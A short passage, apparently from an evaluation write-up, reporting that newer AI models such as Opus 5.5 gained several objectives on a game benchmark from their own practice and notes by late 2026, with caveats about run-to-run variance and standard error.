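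The gain of five objectives is nearly a quarter of the maximum score, but it's the best result from several settings, so it may overstate what Opus 5.5 usually learns. Each of the smaller gains is less certain on its own. If runs vary as much as assumed earlier, a gain of two objectives, measured from five runs with practice and five without, is only about one standard error above zero. But several models now show gains of this size, whereas none did in July, and chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

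At launch, an expert's written advice added 2 to 3.5 objectives to a model's score. Three months later, several newer models gained about as much from their own practice and notes, and Opus 5.5 gained more. The finding that models don't learn from playing this game probably held for the models of July 2026, at least with the harness they had, but it is no longer true of the best models.
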